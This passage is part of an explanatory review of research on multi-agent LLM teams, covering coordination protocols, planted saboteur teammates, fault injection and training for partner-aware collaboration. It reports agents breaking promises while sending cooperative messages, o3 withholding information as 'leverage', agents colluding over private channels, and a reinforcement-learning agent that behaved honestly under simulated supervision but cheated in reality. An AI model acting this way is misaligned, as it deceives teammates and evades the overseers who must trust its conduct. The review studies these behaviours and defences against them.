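The fourth step would probably have caught the CooperBench agent that promised two parameters and delivered one. The fifth covers the case STORM misses, where a change breaks work a partner has already done. In the shop example, B would have to read the revised contract before finishing, but the harness doesn't check that B then corrects the invoice.

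All of this depends on the worker updating the contract. If A's contract specifies only that the function returns a number, both 0.2 and 20 satisfy it, so A has no reason to revise the contract and the harness gives no warning. STORM would catch the mistake if B wrote second. The two methods therefore cover different errors, and a team could use both.

Xue and colleagues tested AECP on three benchmarks in which agents build a program from a written description. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and every team had three workers. On average, AECP improved the share of tests passed by 28.2% over a team with free messages, 10.6% over a single agent, and 8.5% over a team with separate copies and a central integrator. It finished 16.5% faster than the team with free messages and 24.9% faster than the one with an integrator. The free-message team used the same plan and division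 of work as AECP, so comparing the two is a good test of the protocol as a whole.

These averages also imply that the free-message team did worse than a single agent. The coordination gap therefore appears outside CooperBench, with more recent models, and even when workers share a workspace and can see each other's files.

The researchers also estimated how teams with free messages used their tokens. On one benchmark, the teams used 26.8% to explore code that another agent had already explored and 22.2% to redo work after agents had made incompatible decisions. A language model did the classification, so these shares are approximate.

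Relic tests whether a written rule is enough or whether it must also be enforced. In one experiment, a new team received rules that an earlier team had developed, such as a requirement to review interface changes against current test results. Teams without inherited rules passed 25.4% of test cases. Teams that could read the rules passed 34.6%, and teams whose harness also enforced them passed 41.2%. The difference between reading and enforcing is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6 points. In a separate comparison, developing and applying rules raised average token use from 4.3 million to 7.3 million per run.

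### When correct decisions don't fit together

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) examines when a team can fail even though every agent acts sensibly on what it knows. Several states of the world might produce the same observation, so an agent may not know which state it is in. The paper's main result is that the agent can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every possible observation, at least one action is valid in all the states that could have produced it.

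Suppose B has to write the invoice code without knowing whether the tax function returns 0.2 or 20. Code that multiplies by one plus the rate is right only if the function returns 0.2. But B doesn't need to know which it returns, because code that first divides any number above one by 100 works in both cases. If no code worked in both cases, B could only guess. With *k* equally likely possibilities that each need a different action, no strategy succeeds more than 1/*k* of the time.

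More reasoning can't improve on this, and neither can more agents, if they only discuss what they already know. The result doesn't apply if an agent can make a new observation, for example by opening the file or running a test. The theorem also concerns guaranteed success, so an agent may still do well by guessing if some possibilities are much more common than others.

Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which teams changed, reverted and reapplied a shared setting. The model had to name the current version. It solved all 40 when it could see the last event. Hiding that event left three possible histories, and the model then solved between 12 and 17, which isn't significantly better than chance. Longer reasoning, majority votes and separate roles didn't help, but adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40. The hidden-event result follows almost directly from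 the design, so it illustrates the theorem rather than testing it.

Most CooperBench failures, by contrast, are failures of protocol in Heng's terms, and his theorem doesn't make them inevitable. The two Jinja2 agents, for example, had all the necessary information between them, and one had even sent the correct default to the other.

His paper also notes that, even with complete information, decisions that are valid separately or agree in pairs may not be valid together. Suppose three agents record the length of a beam in metres, millimetres and inches. If one divides millimetres by 25 instead of 25.4 to get inches, each conversion looks plausible, but a 1-metre beam becomes 1.016 metres when its length is converted back to metres. Someone has to check the whole loop to see the error. In 40 tasks that involved merging sets of definitions, agents with partial views created hidden collisions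 in nine. Checks between pairs found none of them, while a check of the whole network removed all nine.

A shared budget can fail in a similar way. Heng gave a planner, an executor and a verifier a shared limit of 20 commands. There was a good reason for each command, but the team went over the limit in all five trials, using about three times its budget. When Heng showed the agents the running total, they still went over in four of five trials. When the harness kept the count and refused the 21st command, the team stayed within the limit every time.

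Heng concludes that a limit shared by several agents needs an owner that can enforce it. The experiment supports this as practical advice, but the theorem about missing information can't explain why agents overspent when they could see the total and could have stopped at 20. The harness was certain to keep the team within budget because it blocked every command after the twentieth. The more informative result is that the teams made no less progress on their task, although five trials are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

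## Teammates that act against the team

The CooperBench agents that broke their promises had nothing to gain from it. A team can also contain an agent that repeatedly acts against the plan while sending cooperative messages. In the box task, B might say on every trip that it is getting the blue box, then go for the red one. If B's hidden instructions cause this, asking it to stop won't help, so its partners have to notice the pattern and work around it.

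Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, created teammates that act against the team and measured how the rest of the team coped. They distinguish detection, where a teammate says something is wrong, from correction, where the team responds in a way that could repair the damage. They also separate out calibration, which means matching the level of suspicion to the actual trouble, since constant accusations also waste time.

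### One bad cook out of four

Four agents make onion and tomato soup in a version of Overcooked. Player 1 brings onions to the cutting boards and Player 2 brings tomatoes. Player 3 slices both and carries the slices to the pots, and Player 4 cooks and serves. An episode lasts 180 seconds, and the score is the number of soups served.

Each agent uses one prompt to choose actions and another to write messages. It writes a message when a teammate addresses it or when a program notices signs of trouble, such as an idle pot. The program doesn't tell the agent what is wrong. All four agents ran GPT-5.4 mini, and Player 2 was always the bad one, with one of three hidden personas:

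| Persona | What Player 2 does | Equivalent in the box task | What a teammate has to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reneger | Agrees to a job in chat, then does a different one | B says "blue" and goes for red | One agent's message and its next action |
| Misallocator | Does its own job and takes over other people's | B fetches the blue box, then grabs the red one ahead of A | Every agent's actions and everyone's roles |
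| Disruptor | Keeps its role and its word, but leaves items on out-of-the-way tables | B takes the blue box off its shelf and leaves it in a far corner | The team's progress over many steps |

Heo and colleagues describe how the effort of making these comparisons grows. Checking a promise takes the same effort for any team size. The effort of checking for role conflicts grows with the square of the number of agents, and the effort of checking progress grows with the length of the episode. They therefore expected the Disruptor to be the hardest to catch, because each misplaced tomato looks harmless by itself.

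The experiment used three kitchens, four versions of Player 2 (the three personas and a normal agent) and two levels of monitoring, with 30 episodes for each combination, or 720 in total. In a check, each persona misbehaved in its intended way in about 30% of the relevant steps, so differences between them shouldn't come from how often they misbehaved. But the personas may overlap more than this check suggests. The Reneger's prompt also includes an instruction to do another player's job, yet role violations appeared in only 4.2% of its steps.

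### How quickly teams noticed

The next table gives results under weak monitoring, including repeats with other models. The last three columns show the action at which a teammate first mentioned a problem, out of a maximum of 250.

| Model | Soups: healthy team | Soups: Reneger | Soups: Misallocator | Soups: Disruptor | Noticed: Reneger | Noticed: Misallocator | Noticed: Disruptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
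| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.4 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 47 | 42 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 51 | 47 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 68 | 73 | 112 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 53 | 49 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 58 | 55 | 92 |

With every model, the Disruptor did the most damage and went unnoticed longest. In the main experiment, its effect on output was statistically significant in all three kitchens, while the Reneger's was significant in one and the Misallocator's in none. But four of the five models noticed the Misallocator slightly sooner than the Reneger, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The results therefore support only the part of the theory about slow, cumulative damage.

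The Disruptor's position in the line also affects how quickly teammates notice it. They took 118 to 138 actions to notice one that was cooking or slicing, probably because those players are supposed to help with other jobs early on. This test had only 15 episodes for each position.

In the main experiment, at least one teammate eventually named Player 2 in 90% of episodes with the Reneger, 88% with the Misallocator and 97% with the Disruptor. These rates may overstate how alert the teams were. The chat prompt told agents to address a specific player by name, and any message that asked Player 2 to fix something counted as naming it. A healthy team might well send "Player 2, bring the tomato slice to the board now" to the player who brings the tomatoes, and that message would count. The annotators coded only episodes with a bad teammate, so we don't know how often healthy teams named Player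 2.

### From naming to correction

Because a team can't tell what to do from a culprit's name alone, Heo and colleagues also counted messages that both named Player 2 and described what had gone wrong. At least one such message appeared in 61% of episodes with the Reneger, 54% with the Misallocator and 31% with the Disruptor.

Player 2's persona controlled its actions regardless of what anyone said to it, so these messages could help only if the other three agents reorganized their own work. One teammate of a Reneger wrote, "Player 2, the tomatoes are already in the pot—I'll go serve". This message corrects the team's understanding of the kitchen and reassigns a job without relying on Player 2. In episodes with the Reneger, the speaker changed its own plan in this way in 48.3% of corrective messages.

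The Misallocator was harder to identify because it looked helpful. When teammates complained, it said it was covering the extra job to keep things moving. They at first adjusted their own roles around it, and only later wrote messages restating who was responsible for what.

In 64 of 90 episodes with the Disruptor, an agent made the same request at least twice without adding any information. Agents could see that a tomato slice was missing from the board. It was missing because Player 2 had left a tomato on a distant table several steps earlier, and teammates couldn't fetch it if nobody told them where it was.

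### Whether diagnosis causes recovery

Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover only when one message contains both the name and the diagnosis. Their averages for named culprits include the episodes that also had a diagnosis, but the published figures allow a rough separation:

| Persona | Soups: named and diagnosed | Soups: named only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Misallocator | 6.4 | 5.9 |
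| Disruptor | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The differences are all in the expected direction, but only the one for the Reneger is large. They are also observational, so diagnosis may accompany good results without causing them. Some kitchens may be easier both to cook in and to describe, and a team that is already doing well may have more to report.

The researchers also compared how fast teams served soup before and after they noticed a problem. The rate clearly rose with the Reneger but showed no reliable change with the Disruptor. However, every kitchen starts empty, so the serving rate should rise early in an episode even if nobody corrects anything. Teams noticed the Reneger earlier than the Disruptor, which would make the apparent recovery with the Reneger larger. Comparing each team with a healthy one over the same period would help rule out this explanation.

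An experiment could test whether diagnosis matters by inserting messages at the same moment in matched episodes. The harness would tell the team either "Player 2 is causing the delay" or "Player 2 left the tomato on the far table". If only the second message raises output, the team benefits from knowing what Player 2 did, beyond knowing who caused the delay.

### The cost of suspicion

Under weak monitoring, agents pointed out bottlenecks and asked the responsible player to deal with them. Under strong monitoring, their prompt told them to name the player at fault, describe the problem and give an order. It also listed role takeovers, mismatches between words and actions, and badly placed items as possible causes. These are the behaviours of the three personas, so the prompt might help less against misbehaviour that its author hadn't anticipated.

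| Player 2 | Weak monitoring, matched test | Strong monitoring, matched test | Weak monitoring, all kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.0 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

In the matched test, strong monitoring raised the output of a team with the Disruptor from 2.7 to 4.8 soups but cut a healthy team's output from 8.0 to 5.0. Judging from the chat logs, agents seem to have mistaken ordinary delays for a teammate's failure. Each accusation also interrupted both the agent that wrote it and the one that had to respond.

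On these figures, strong monitoring gains 2.1 soups when there is a Disruptor and loses 3.0 when there isn't. If all teams had to use the same setting, strong monitoring would be the better choice only if more than about 59% of them contained a Disruptor.

Even this may overstate the benefit of strong monitoring. The matched test had 30 pairs of episodes for each version of Player 2, and its weak-monitoring averages differ from those for all kitchens in the last column, which Heo and colleagues don't explain. If teams facing a Disruptor normally make 4.7 soups under weak monitoring, the gain from strong monitoring almost disappears, while a healthy team still loses 2.4 soups. Their evidence that suspicion harms healthy teams is therefore much stronger than their evidence that it helps teams facing a Disruptor.

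They suggest monitoring the whole team's output and stock of ingredients, and raising an alarm only once enough evidence has built up. This seems sensible for a Disruptor, whose damage shows up in the totals, but they haven't tested it.

### Faulty agents in different team structures

Some teams can tolerate a bad member because of how they are organized. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared six existing systems on programming, maths, translation and judging which of two texts is better. The systems ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and each had one faulty agent at a time.

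The researchers introduced faults in two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to identify how an agent could fail without attracting attention and to rewrite the agent's role description to match. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged but alters its messages before they reach its partners, by default corrupting 20% of the lines or sentences in every message. AutoInject allows exact control over the errors, while an agent transformed by AutoTransform sometimes fails to make any.

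| Structure | How the agents communicate | Systems | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |
| Flat | All exchange messages as equals | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | One directs or judges others, who also talk to each other | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |

(The paper's conclusion instead gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two methods, without reconciling these with the 5.5%.)

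Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchy, but the protection may come from redundancy. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question and a judge sees both answers, so a sound answer is still available when one debater is faulty. In Self-collaboration, only one agent writes code, and its mistakes go straight to the tester. The experiment has only two systems per structure, so it can't separate the effect of hierarchy from that of redundancy.

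The damage also depended on the task. Performance fell by an average of 22.6% in programming, 9.9% in maths, 5.4% in text evaluation and 4.7% in translation. In a few cases, the injected errors improved the result. For example, one agent noticed an injected bug and asked its partner to fix it, and the rewrite also removed an older bug that neither had noticed.

Two defences worked well. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's role description that allows it to question its partners' work. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects errors before passing them on. These are the programming scores, out of 100, for Self-collaboration:

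| Defence | No fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Together, the defences recovered 96% of the loss from AutoTransform and 93% of the loss from AutoInject. They didn't reduce a healthy team's accuracy, whereas strong monitoring in the kitchen hurt healthy teams. This is probably because programming agents take turns, so one can inspect the code before anyone builds on it, while cooks who stop to accuse each other make fewer soups. The figures don't count the extra model calls, and the Inspector itself must be trustworthy.

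### What later work found about structure

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the ranking. The researchers dropped, delayed or corrupted messages in 100 web, software and office tasks. Flat teams still succeeded in 53.0% of runs with these faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

The two studies use "flat" and "hierarchical" differently. Zhou and colleagues' flat team is a chain with an extra direct link that carries the worker's evidence to the agent that makes the final decision. Their hierarchical team has one supervisor and one worker, with no second opinion. The flat teams' advantage came almost entirely from cases where the fault hit the evidence on its way to a checker, because the extra link still delivered an intact copy. When the fault hit an earlier message, flat teams did no better than the others.

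Both studies therefore fit the idea that a team survives a fault if good information can reach the decision by another route. The link in Zhou and colleagues' flat team protects against a bad connection but not a bad worker, who would send the same false evidence along both routes. Protecting against a bad worker would require a second worker. *ResMAS* (2026) similarly found that teams withstand random agent failures better when they have more agents and more links between them.

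Group discussion can also weaken a saboteur's influence. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams rank items by their usefulness after a shipwreck or a crash on the Moon. They gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group, but the teams' results hardly suffered. The researchers suggest that the agents compromise between everyone's views, which weakens the effect of both bad and expert advice. In separate runs, one member had the experts' reasoning and the others knew it, yet the teams' error was 59% to 82% higher than that member's alone.

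Pappu and colleagues also report that, on five sets of exam-style questions, teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a perfect selector, which picks a correct member for every question whenever there is one. On the set with the 41.1% shortfall, the team scored 28% and its best single member 29%, so always choosing that member would have barely improved the score. The researchers tested sabotage only in teams without an expert, so the tradeoff between resisting saboteurs and using experts is still a hypothesis.

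*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports the most optimistic result, that teams of seven agents kept their consensus on school-level maths problems with up to six malicious members. Classical theory guarantees agreement only if fewer than a third of the members are malicious, which means at most two in a team of seven. An agent can work out a simple sum for itself and ignore what the others claim. This protection seems to fail on harder questions, as in the debates described earlier, where a correct minority rarely prevailed.

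### Withholding help without being told to

The experimenters created every bad teammate described so far. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence of agents working against a team without being told to. Ten copies of a model each hold different pieces of information and need pieces from the others to complete tasks. A public directory shows who has what. Sharing is free, and the sender keeps its copy. In the prompt, the experimenters tell every agent to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

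The best strategy is to ask for whatever is missing, send whatever others request, and submit finished tasks at once. A program that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% of that. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time:

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated | Requests answered truthfully in normal play |
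|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 60.1% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 108.1% |

The first three columns of figures show completed tasks as a share of the program's result. (Gemini's 108.1% means that it also sent information nobody had asked for.)

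When the harness answered every request, o3 did almost perfectly, so it understood the task. When the harness sent the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 did as badly as before. Its private reasoning notes suggest that it withheld information deliberately. In 39.3% of them, it planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had nothing to bargain for.

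The evidence that o3-mini withheld information is weaker. It truthfully answered 94.6% of requests in normal play, and its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when the harness sent the requests automatically. Automatic requests should only have helped a cooperative agent, so the large number of them may have changed its behaviour. Low scores in that condition are therefore an unreliable sign of withholding unless other evidence supports it, as it does for o3.

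A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about 49% of the program's. Adding the best strategy to the prompt raised o3's output by 83%. An agent determined to harm its team wouldn't respond this way to being told to share. It seems more likely that o3 treated the game as a negotiation, although nothing in its instructions suggested one.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion, where some members coordinate at the expense of the whole team. They gave two agents in a cooperative task a private channel without suggesting any use for it. Most of the 19 models they tested showed some tendency to collude. The researchers measured collusion from both the agents' messages and their actions, because agents often planned to collude and then didn't.

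Some apparent collusion may be ordinary teamwork. In one message that the researchers present as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a high-priority job that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take another to avoid duplication. A pair can also lower the team's score unintentionally by splitting the work badly. The team still loses output, but a private agreement doesn't by itself show that the pair is acting against its team.

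Agents can also do harm by being too helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), coding agents did each other favours that broke software that absent teams relied on. The GPT agents refused to do the favours in 7.5% of cases and the DeepSeek agents in 2.0%. In the simulated market of *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a classifier labelled 12.6% of agents' emails as false, manipulative, threatening or collusive, but those agents were competitors with no shared task.

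### What planted saboteurs can tell us

Planted faults show how a team reacts to a particular kind of misbehaviour, but not how often it would arise by itself, since the experimenter sets the rate. The o3 results suggest that unprompted misbehaviour may also be easier to change. The kitchen's bad cook couldn't change whatever anyone said, whereas o3 withheld much less once it had a small reason to share. A team facing unprompted misbehaviour may therefore do well to change the agent's instructions or incentives before working around it.

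The number of bad agents matters even more. The Overcooked teams had three sound members who could cover for the fourth. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, all ten agents were copies of the same model, so the tendency to withhold could affect every member, leaving none to compensate. Many real teams also consist of copies of one model, so the Overcooked results may be too optimistic for them. Adding copies wouldn't provide the second opinion that protected Huang and colleagues' debate teams.

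## How training shapes responses to partners

A small bonus for sharing made o3 share much more, so an agent's behaviour towards partners depends partly on what it treats as success. Developers usually teach chat models what counts as success through preference training. A rater (a person or another model) compares two replies to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred reply more likely. This works well when one user asks a question and reads the answer.

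In a team, the value of a message depends on what partners do after reading it. "Take the box on the left" is a clear instruction that most raters would like, but it is useless if the partner takes the wrong box. When it receives a partner's suggestion, a model trained to satisfy one user may adopt a wrong idea because it sounds reasonable, or ignore a good one because its training never rewarded it for using a partner's ideas.

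### When a partner changes the action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, provide the mathematical model that later work on this problem uses. They extend the ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent's chosen action always takes effect, to a modified-action Markov decision process:

*M* = ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*_S, *P*_A, *R*, γ⟩.

The states *S*, actions *A*, transition probabilities *P*_S and rewards *R* have their usual meanings, and γ sets how much less a later reward counts. The new part is *P*_A(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* takes effect in state *s* when the agent follows policy π. The action that takes effect can differ from the one the policy chose, for example because of a safety filter, a faulty motor or a partner that misunderstands an instruction.

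Suppose A and B face each other across a table with two boxes. The box on A's left is worth one point, and the other is empty. A says "left" or "right", and B opens the box on that side. With probability *m*, B uses its own left and right, which are the reverse of A's. Otherwise, it uses A's. On average, saying "left" earns 1 − *m* points and saying "right" earns *m*. If B always uses A's directions, A's best policy is to say "left". If *m* is 0.8, that policy earns only 0.2 on average, and A does better by saying "right", which earns 0.8.

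Whether A learns this depends on which action the learning algorithm records. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value *Q* of each action from the Bellman optimality equation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the next state *s*′. If the algorithm records the box that B opened, A learns that opening the left box earns a point and keeps saying "left", however often B gets it wrong. *P*_A doesn't appear in the equation, and Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy satisfying it is optimal for the environment without modification. If the algorithm records the word that A said, B's mistakes become part of the environment and A switches to "right". Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward also keep their guarantee.

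Langlois and Everitt see ignoring modifications as a possible advantage. In one of their experiments, an agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and cheating earned more than honest work in both. Before each real run, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and aborted the run if the agent cheated in the simulation. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning produced an agent that tried to cheat in both settings, so the supervisor caught it. A method that directly maximized reward produced an agent that behaved honestly in simulation and cheated in reality. Developers may therefore want an agent that doesn't adapt to its overseer, even though the same agent would keep saying "left" to a confused partner.

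### Intervention agents in group discussions

Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, applied this model to agents that join a group discussion and ask questions to make its members reconsider. These intervention agents aren't supposed to give the answer. The groups worked on two tasks:

- In the Wason card task, a group of two to six sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and has to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is to flip A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it.
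- In the Weights Task, three members work out the weights of five coloured blocks with a balance scale. They know only that the red block weighs 10 grams.

An intervention can easily change before the group turns it into a decision. For instance, an agent might point the group towards the 7 without saying that the 4 is irrelevant. If a member then proposes A, 7 and 4, the group has used the hint but still has the wrong answer.

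To create training data, GPT-4o played both the intervention agent and the group. At each turn it wrote several possible interventions and the group's response to each, then scored them from 1 to 10 for their effect on progress. The best and worst formed a pair. The researchers used these dialogues to train Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, in six ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates single interventions.
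- Behaviour cloning (BC) imitates interventions from whole expert dialogues.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) and identity preference optimization (IPO) learn from the pairs, with different loss functions.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is reinforcement learning, here with scores from a separate model trained on the pairs.
- The Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF) also learns from the pairs but pays special attention to the disagreement that called for an intervention.

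FAAF minimizes the average of

(1/(2β) − (Δ*R* + Δ*R*′))².

Δ*R* measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better intervention when the prompt describes the group's disagreement. Δ*R*′ measures the same shift without the description, and β sets the target size of the combined shift.

In the tests, the trained agents joined 50 role-played groups per task for ten turns. Each group member was a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini. An extended abstract by Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026) for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents reports the same results but gives the model as GPT-4o. In the ordinary condition, members could respond as they liked. In the explicit modification condition, members were prompted to acknowledge each intervention but leave it out of their next action.

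GPT-4o extracted the groups' positions from the dialogues for scoring. In the card task, groups received an exact score for choosing the correct pair of cards and a partial score of a quarter point for each card they correctly included or left out. In the Weights Task, common ground was the number of statements about the blocks that all members agreed on at the end, minus a deduction for errors.

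| Method | Exact score: ordinary | Exact score: modified | Partial score: ordinary | Partial score: modified | Adjusted common ground: ordinary | Adjusted common ground: modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.5% | 28.3% | 80.6% | 70.2% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| PPO | 40.9% | 38.2% | 76.7% | 76.3% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| BC | 36.9% | 47.4% | 81.2% | 80.9% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% | 4.9 | 5.3 |
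| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 82.5% | 77.4% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 85.1% | 84.4% | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Groups with the FAAF agent were the most accurate in the card task in both conditions. Groups agreed on 18% to 21% of the possible statements under every method, but the statements FAAF groups agreed on were more often correct. In the Weights Task, FAAF had a large lead only when members disregarded the interventions.

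FAAF's leads of five to seven percentage points over the next-best method in the exact score could be chance. The published standard errors are about one point, presumably because the researchers counted each member or turn as a separate observation, although members of one group influence each other. If each of the 50 groups is counted once, as a success or a failure, the standard error is about seven points at a success rate near one half.

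Telling members not to use the interventions also did oddly little harm. The partial score fell for all six methods, but the exact score rose for four of them, and so did adjusted common ground. Nath and colleagues suggest that members who resisted an intervention kept restating the issue until their beliefs converged. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may reason better when it doesn't follow a small model's advice. Groups with no intervention agent would help decide between these explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include any.

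### Which guarantee fails

Nath and colleagues describe the effect of the group on an intervention as

*P*_A(*a* | *s*, π_I) = Σ π_I(*a*′ | *s*) π_C(*a* | *s*, *a*′),

where the sum runs over the messages *a*′ that the intervention agent might send, and *a* is what the collaborators make of the message. They prove that DPO and IPO lead to a policy that satisfies the Bellman equation for a dialogue without this modification. Once collaborators reinterpret messages, the policy is no longer guaranteed to earn the highest reward.

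The policy can still be good without the guarantee. With two boxes on the table, "left" remains the best message as long as B misunderstands less than half the time. The argument also assumes that the preferences don't depend on what the group does with a message. This is only partly true of the training data, because GPT-4o wrote the group's response to each intervention before scoring it.

The theorem also doesn't explain why FAAF did best. FAAF's loss function has no term for the listener's response, although Nath and colleagues say that FAAF models how listeners reinterpret interventions. It learns from the same fixed pairs as DPO and IPO but puts more emphasis on the group's disagreement. FAAF's results suggest that recognizing what a group disagrees about is useful, which would be true even if everyone took each intervention at face value.

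### Learning when to take advice

Collaborators must decide which suggestions to follow. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) gives an example with the cards U, S, 8 and 9, where the task is to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is to flip U and 9, but the collaborator plans to flip only U. An intervention agent suggests also flipping the 8 to see if it has a vowel. Flipping the 8 can't test the rule, which allows anything behind an even number, but the suggestion sounds sensible and a collaborator that has learned to be agreeable may accept it.

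Nath and Krishnaswamy argue that standard training can't reliably teach a model to separate a partner's bad suggestions from good ones, because the model treats a suggestion as just more text in its history. They prove that a policy optimal without the partner generally isn't optimal with it, and they apply this result to DPO, IPO and standard reinforcement learning.

The theorem has a limited scope. The suggestion arrives before the collaborator acts, so nobody modifies the collaborator's action. If the partner's policy is fixed, as it was in the experiments, the suggestion can be part of the state in an ordinary Markov decision process, and an optimal policy for that process is the best response to the partner. Reinforcement learning on complete dialogues with the partner could in principle find this policy. But developers usually train models on single replies, so training doesn't include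 what a partner does next.

Their method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), adds a test to the training objective: would the agent give the same reply if it had been told that the suggestion was useless? It maximizes

E[Σ γᵗ *U*] − λ_H *D*(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_I *D*(π ‖ π_CF).

*U* is the task reward. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first penalty keeps the policy π close to π_ref, a model that imitates expert collaborators. The second penalizes differences between π and π_CF, the same model with a warning added to its prompt, such as "The intervention agent's suggestion will definitely not improve your performance." The suggestion itself stays in the prompt. Nath and Krishnaswamy call this goal counterfactual invariance, because the reply should stay the same in a hypothetical world where the suggestion can't help.

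Suppose the agent agrees to flip the 8 with probability 0.7 normally, but only 0.2 after the warning. The divergence is 0.58 because most of the agent's willingness came from trusting the adviser. Now suppose the adviser suggests flipping the 9 because a vowel behind it would break the rule. The agent can check this reasoning for itself, so it agrees with probability 0.9 normally and 0.85 after the warning, a divergence of only 0.01. The second penalty therefore discourages agreeing to flip the 8 but barely affects agreeing to flip the 9.

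The penalty alone doesn't identify the correct suggestion. An agent that accepted every suggestion, with or without the warning, would incur no penalty, and neither would one that ignored them all. The task reward must therefore distinguish the correct suggestion, by adding a point for supporting the 9 and subtracting one for supporting the 8.

The penalty could be harmful when a partner has private information. If B says it has looked behind the 9 and found a vowel, A can't check this by reasoning. A should rely on the report if B is trustworthy. But a warning that B's message is useless would reasonably change A's answer, and ICR would penalize that change. Everyone in the card task sees the same cards, so the task can't show how serious this problem is. In the household and CooperBench experiments, agents depended on such reports all the time.

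### Training and testing ICR

Training proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-4o plays both the intervention agent and the collaborators in dialogues of 15 turns, which the researchers record.
2. Llama-3-8B learns to imitate the recorded collaborators. This gives the reference policy and the starting point for ICR.
3. The model reads a recorded dialogue with its latest suggestion and writes a new reply.
4. The program adds the warning to the prompt and calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same reply. This takes one extra pass through the model and no new text.
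5. The program computes the task reward and both penalties, and PPO updates the model. It then repeats steps 3 to 5 with other recorded turns.

The test groups did both tasks with GPT-4o as a fixed intervention agent, in 100 dialogues of 15 turns each per task. Collaborators wrote ordinary messages in the free-dialogue version. In the restricted version, they could state only structured beliefs, such as "green > red", or a stance on each card. The Weights Task score multiplies the size of the common ground by the share of its statements that are correct, and the card score gives partial credit. PSO-Intent is a baseline prompted with the statement that the suggestions will automatically help.

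| Training method | Weights: free dialogue | Weights: restricted | Cards: free dialogue | Cards: restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.97 | 6.04 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| DPO | 9.56 | 7.60 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| IPO | 7.64 | 6.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| PPO | 7.37 | 7.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| PSO-Intent | 8.09 | 6.35 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| ICR | 14.06 | 10.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

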